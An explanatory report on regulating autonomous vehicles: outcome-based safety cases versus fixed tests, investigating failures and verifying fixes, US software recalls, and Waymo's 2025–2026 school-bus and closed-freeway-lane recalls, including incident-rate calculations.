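The Japanese co-chair of the UN working group told the forum in March that the group's texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with setting a single fixed threshold for performance. The manufacturer has to show that the car is safe enough, but can choose how to do so.

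There are good reasons for this. Driverless cars have different sensors, software and operating areas, so a test written for a robotaxi in Phoenix may be useless for a bus in Oslo. Companies can also train software to pass a known test. If the law required a car to stop for a dummy in a dark uniform with its right palm raised, every approved car would probably do so, but some would still miss an officer in a raincoat raising the left palm. Even when no company has trained its software for the test, a small test proves little, as the earlier trial calculations showed.

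Outcome-based rules are more work for the authority, however, because its staff have to find the weak point in a long argument written by people who know the system far better than they do. Two authorities may reach different conclusions about the same car, and when countries recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer has a reason to apply to the more lenient one. The benchmark "as good as a careful driver" is also hard to test for stop commands, because there are statistics on how often human drivers crash but no comparable record of how often careful drivers fail to obey an officer.

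Fixed tests avoid some of these problems because everyone can see the limit and compare the results. They suit the parts of a stop command that should work the same way in every car. A regulator can set a maximum time from a passenger's emergency request to a standstill, just as the ISO standard for slow shuttles sets a maximum deceleration. It can also require a car to remain stopped while a lorry blocks its view of the officer for a minute. California's 30-second limit for answering calls is a similar rule, which a police department can check with a stopwatch.

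The better arrangement is probably a short list of compulsory tests, with a safety case for everything else. The tests would catch a car that lacks a basic skill, as more than half the systems in the Chinese competition did, and the safety case would have to cover raincoats, low sun and crowded junctions. Authorities applying Regulation 185 may be able to begin without an amendment. If assessors can choose their confirmatory tests from a company's own safety claims, they can include an officer standing behind a lorry in the first test.

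## Investigating a failure and checking that the fix worked

No approval process or test programme catches every fault, so an operator needs a plan for when a car fails to stop for an officer or a school bus. It has to save the evidence, keep other cars out of the same situation, find the cause, report it, change the software, check the change for side effects and measure whether the failure recurs. Waymo went through this process for school buses in 2025 and for closed freeway lanes in 2026, and both times its cars made the same kind of mistake again after the company had finished the repair.

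### From the first log to the repair

The operator should copy a car's logs and video and note its software version before returning it to service, because the car may overwrite its recordings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, is a good checklist of what to save. For each incident, the agency asked for the software version, the time the car requested remote help, and video of what remote staff did. It also asked for video of the road from at least 30 seconds before the violation until 30 seconds after it, synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions about other road users. These records let an engineer tell whether the car failed to detect the bus's stop arm or detected it and planned to drive on.

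Every car running the same software may have the same fault. Until engineers know the cause, the operator can keep the fleet out of situations like the one in which the car failed, for instance by keeping it off freeways or away from school streets at the start and end of the school day. The restriction should be broad at first, because an early guess at the cause may be wrong.

To confirm a suspected cause, engineers can recreate the incident in simulation. The old software should fail, and the same software with only the suspected fault corrected should pass. If they test a release with several changes, they can't tell from a good result which change worked. Waymo's school-bus update included other improvements to how cars behave around stopped buses. Including them was sensible, but it made the effect of the main repair harder to isolate.

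Tests for side effects should focus on whatever the repair made less important. The school-bus repair ranked staying stopped above getting out of other vehicles' way, so testers should drive a fire engine up behind a car stopped for a school bus. Waymo's June freeway repair made cars slow down when they detected possible roadworks, so testers should check how often cars brake in fast traffic for roadworks that aren't there.

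### How a US software recall works

In the United States, a recall is a legal process for correcting a safety defect, and it doesn't necessarily take any vehicles off the road. The manufacturer files a report with NHTSA that describes the product, the number of units, the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. NHTSA publishes the report and gives the recall a number. Owners of ordinary cars then get a letter and may have to visit a dealer. Waymo owns its fleet and updates the software itself, so it doesn't need to send letters and can finish a repair before it files.

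A company can also file a report before it has a repair. It then needs an interim remedy to reduce the danger while engineers work on a permanent one. For a driverless car, this usually means narrowing the operational design domain, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

After a recall, the manufacturer has to send NHTSA eight quarterly status reports and then three annual ones, as the agency reminded Waymo in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). These reports mainly track how many vehicles have been repaired, which is useful when millions of owners have to visit a dealer. A robotaxi fleet can reach 100% within days, but that figure doesn't show whether the repair works. To find out, NHTSA can open a recall query, which may lead it to demand a new or wider recall.

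### The school-bus recall

The first federal investigation began with a news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. On 22 September 2025 the car approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the bus's left side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

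Waymo's engineers were by then investigating a rise in such events. They traced it to the August software release, which had reached most of the fleet in mid-September and had caused the cars' software to determine that they were in a bus's way. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it gradually between 5 and 17 November, according to its filing with NHTSA. On 2 December the company's Safety Board decided on a recall, which Waymo filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles.

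The last cars received the update on 17 November, which Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) gives as the date of the update. When each car received it affects how investigators classify incidents during the rollout. Austin's school district counted five violations in November, and some of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports another violation on 1 December, after every car had the update. Waymo's filing nine days later listed 12 citations related to the defect, the last from 14 November. Either the company attributed the December violation to something else or it had not received a citation for it. This may also help explain why Waymo counted 12 cases and the district 19, since the district included every violation it had documented,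 whatever the cause.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off, which would have been a reasonable temporary measure. The company evidently didn't do this everywhere, because one of its cars was driving on a school-bus route in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026.

That car stopped correctly for a bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence but does not yet determine the probable cause.

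The November repair was meant to stop the ADS from prioritizing other vehicles' progress over staying stopped. In this case, the ADS stayed stopped until a worker gave it wrong information, so the repair could have been working correctly. To prevent a repeat, Waymo would have to change the question put to the worker, the images the worker sees or the worker's power to release the car. The violation looks the same from the roadside in both cases, so an operator that checks only for the original software fault would miss the worker's error.

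### Why NHTSA reopened the question

NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the original recall, on 6 November 2026 and announced it three days later. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which summarises the opening document, reports that the agency had found "a large number of reported incidents" and concluded that most happened after 17 November 2025. The agency will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) adds that Atlanta's public schools had recorded six violations, in addition to Austin's 19.

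The majority of incidents can come after a repair even if it greatly reduced their rate, because the period after the repair can be much longer than the period before it. NHTSA keeps the totals confidential, so suppose, for illustration, that it found 40 incidents before the repair and 60 after. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November, or 18 million miles at 2 million miles a week. If the agency kept counting until November 2026, the later period includes about 36 weeks of school, or 144 million miles at 4 million miles a week. The rate would have fallen from 2.2 incidents per million miles to 0.4, a reduction of about 80%.

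If the count instead stopped around 20 January, when Waymo's answers to NHTSA were due, the later period includes only about seven weeks of school. At the earlier pace, the cars would have driven 14 million miles, and 60 incidents would mean that the rate had nearly doubled. Without the dates and totals, outsiders can't tell whether the repair helped a lot or not at all. However, it didn't eliminate the violations, which endanger children crossing the road.

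Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny couldn't check this claim. If it is true, most of the later incidents may have happened in the first few months after the recall, and further changes may have corrected what the original repair missed. But citations undercount violations, because somebody has to see the violation and issue the ticket. Waymo found the first event it linked to the defect through its own monitoring, and that event never led to a citation.

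### The closed-lane recalls

Waymo's problem with freeway closures began earlier than the news reports from November suggest. The dates below come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA and, for the autumn, mostly from press accounts of a later filing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix; Waymo restricts freeway driving, then lifts the restriction after adding safeguards |
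| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the cars and begins returning them to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents; Waymo updates the software again on 6 November |
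| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| Mid-November | California bans Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stops using freeways nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles without a final remedy |

News reports give different dates for the June recall because it had several milestones. The board made its decision on 8 June, NHTSA's letter dates the manufacturer's report 12 June, and the first published version of that report has a submission date of 17 June. In that version, Waymo promised NHTSA only "software improvements" and additional operating procedures. It described the finished remedy in an amended version on 2 July.

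In both versions of its filing with NHTSA, Waymo gave two causes: a wrong priority in the planner and a failure to recognise the construction zone. The Phoenix cars had missed the signs, which is a recognition fault. According to the amended filing, the remedy changed recognition, priorities and speed, improved the response to emergency vehicles in construction zones, and gave remote staff more ability to help. Waymo resumed freeway driving four days before the last car had the new software, though it may have allowed only updated cars back on freeways.

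The remedy was more complete than the safeguards Waymo had added after Phoenix, but the same kind of incident happened again in the autumn. On 6 November the company installed another update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice that Wilkins quotes. Three days later, three cars drove into coned-off lanes. The notice's wording suggests that the update steered cars away from known closures. If so, it would have been little help at a closure the company didn't know about, where a car has to recognise the cones itself.

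California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A spokesman told Rivers that the company's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were present. The agency cited three entries into construction zones near Burlingame and the car that tried to pass police during a traffic break, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The ban appears to have taken effect in the week of 9 November, based on a Claims Journal article that was published on 23 November, but apparently written the previous Friday, and that dated the ban to "last week". Waymo had suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country by 18 November.

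That suspension is the interim remedy under the November recall, and Waymo was still working on a permanent one at the end of the month. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, including cars with the newer sixth-generation system, according to Rivers's description of the November documents. The Machine Record mentions a report that it covers 3,871, which is the June figure. Waymo filed a separate recall over officers' hand signals on the same day, covering the same number of cars.

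### Did the June repair reduce the rate?

An engineer can compare incidents per million miles before and after a repair. Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage, but if a tenth of the 4 million miles its cars drove each week was on freeways, they drove 400,000 freeway miles a week.

| Period | Incidents | Assumed freeway miles | Incidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April–19 May | 13 | 2.8 million | 4.6 |
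| 1 October–9 November | 11 | 2.3 million | 4.8 |

The two rates are practically the same:

rate after / rate before = 4.8 / 4.6 ≈ 1.0

With only 24 incidents, luck could have changed this ratio a good deal. A standard way to measure the uncertainty is to treat that total as fixed and work out which true ratios could plausibly have split it into 13 and 11. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.5, so the repair may have cut the rate by more than half, or the rate may have more than doubled.

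The choice of dates matters even more. Waymo's cars returned to freeways on 25 June, but the published count of new incidents starts on 1 October. If there were none in between, the later period should include the summer, which makes it 7.9 million miles long. The rate then falls to 1.4 incidents per million miles, about 70% below the earlier rate, with an interval from 27% to 88%. Changing the start date makes the same 11 incidents look like the result of a partly successful repair instead of a failed one. A company should choose the start and end dates before it counts incidents, and the later period should start when the repaired cars begin driving in the relevant conditions.

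These intervals are also too narrow because they treat the incidents as independent. Twelve of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days. If the seven Bay Area cars all met the same row of cones, they provided little more evidence than one car would have. An analyst could count each closure once, but would then have only a handful of cases to compare.

Two of the simplifications probably make the repair look worse than it was. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so the cars covered fewer miles than the table assumes and the original rate was higher than it shows. The fleet had also grown by autumn, so the later mileage was probably higher and the later rate lower. The amount of roadwork may also have risen or fallen. Dividing by the number of closures the cars encountered would be better. In the school-bus investigation, NHTSA similarly asked how often each car had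 come across a stopped bus.

The cars had eight incidents in the 37 days before the 6 November update, about one every five days, and then three on a single day after it. This gives no sign that the update helped, though it doesn't prove that the update made the cars worse.

Waymo will need a long period without incidents to show that its next repair works. To show, for example, that the rate is at least 90% below the spring level, or no more than 0.46 incidents per million freeway miles, it would need about 6.5 million freeway miles with no incident. That figure comes from the rule of dividing 3 by the rate, and equals 16 weeks of driving at the assumed pace. The cars can't drive those miles while they are banned, so Waymo will have to begin with track tests, simulation and perhaps supervised driving.

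Evidence that a repair has failed can come much sooner. If one repaired car's log shows that it detected the cones and drove between them to avoid another hazard, the repair has failed in that situation, however low the overall rate is.

### Waymo's defence and its critics

Waymo told Claims Journal that its technology outperforms comparable human drivers and greatly reduces crashes that injure people. The company reported no collisions in the school-bus cases behind its 2025 recall or in the 11 closed-lane incidents. It also believed its November 2025 update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

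The comparison with human drivers around school buses is plausible, but Waymo didn't publish figures that outsiders could use to check it. Five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus in the January case had human drivers. Waymo's engineers deserve credit for tracing the original fault and updating the whole fleet within eight weeks of the first known event, far faster than millions of owners could visit a dealer.

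The Austin school district and California's regulators were more concerned with the repeated violations. Their case is strongest for closed freeway lanes, which the cars entered again after the safeguards in April, the recall in June and the update in November. The lack of collisions is limited reassurance to a road crew that relies on the lane being empty. The freeway ban was justified, given that cars entered closed lanes three times within three days of an update.

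The comparison with human drivers is also incomplete. When one person ignores a stop arm, the police can ticket them, and other drivers aren't affected. A software fault can repeat in thousands of cars until somebody fixes it, but one good fix can remove it from all of them. Waymo could strengthen its case by publishing, for each software release, how many stopped buses and closed lanes its cars encountered and how often they failed to stop.
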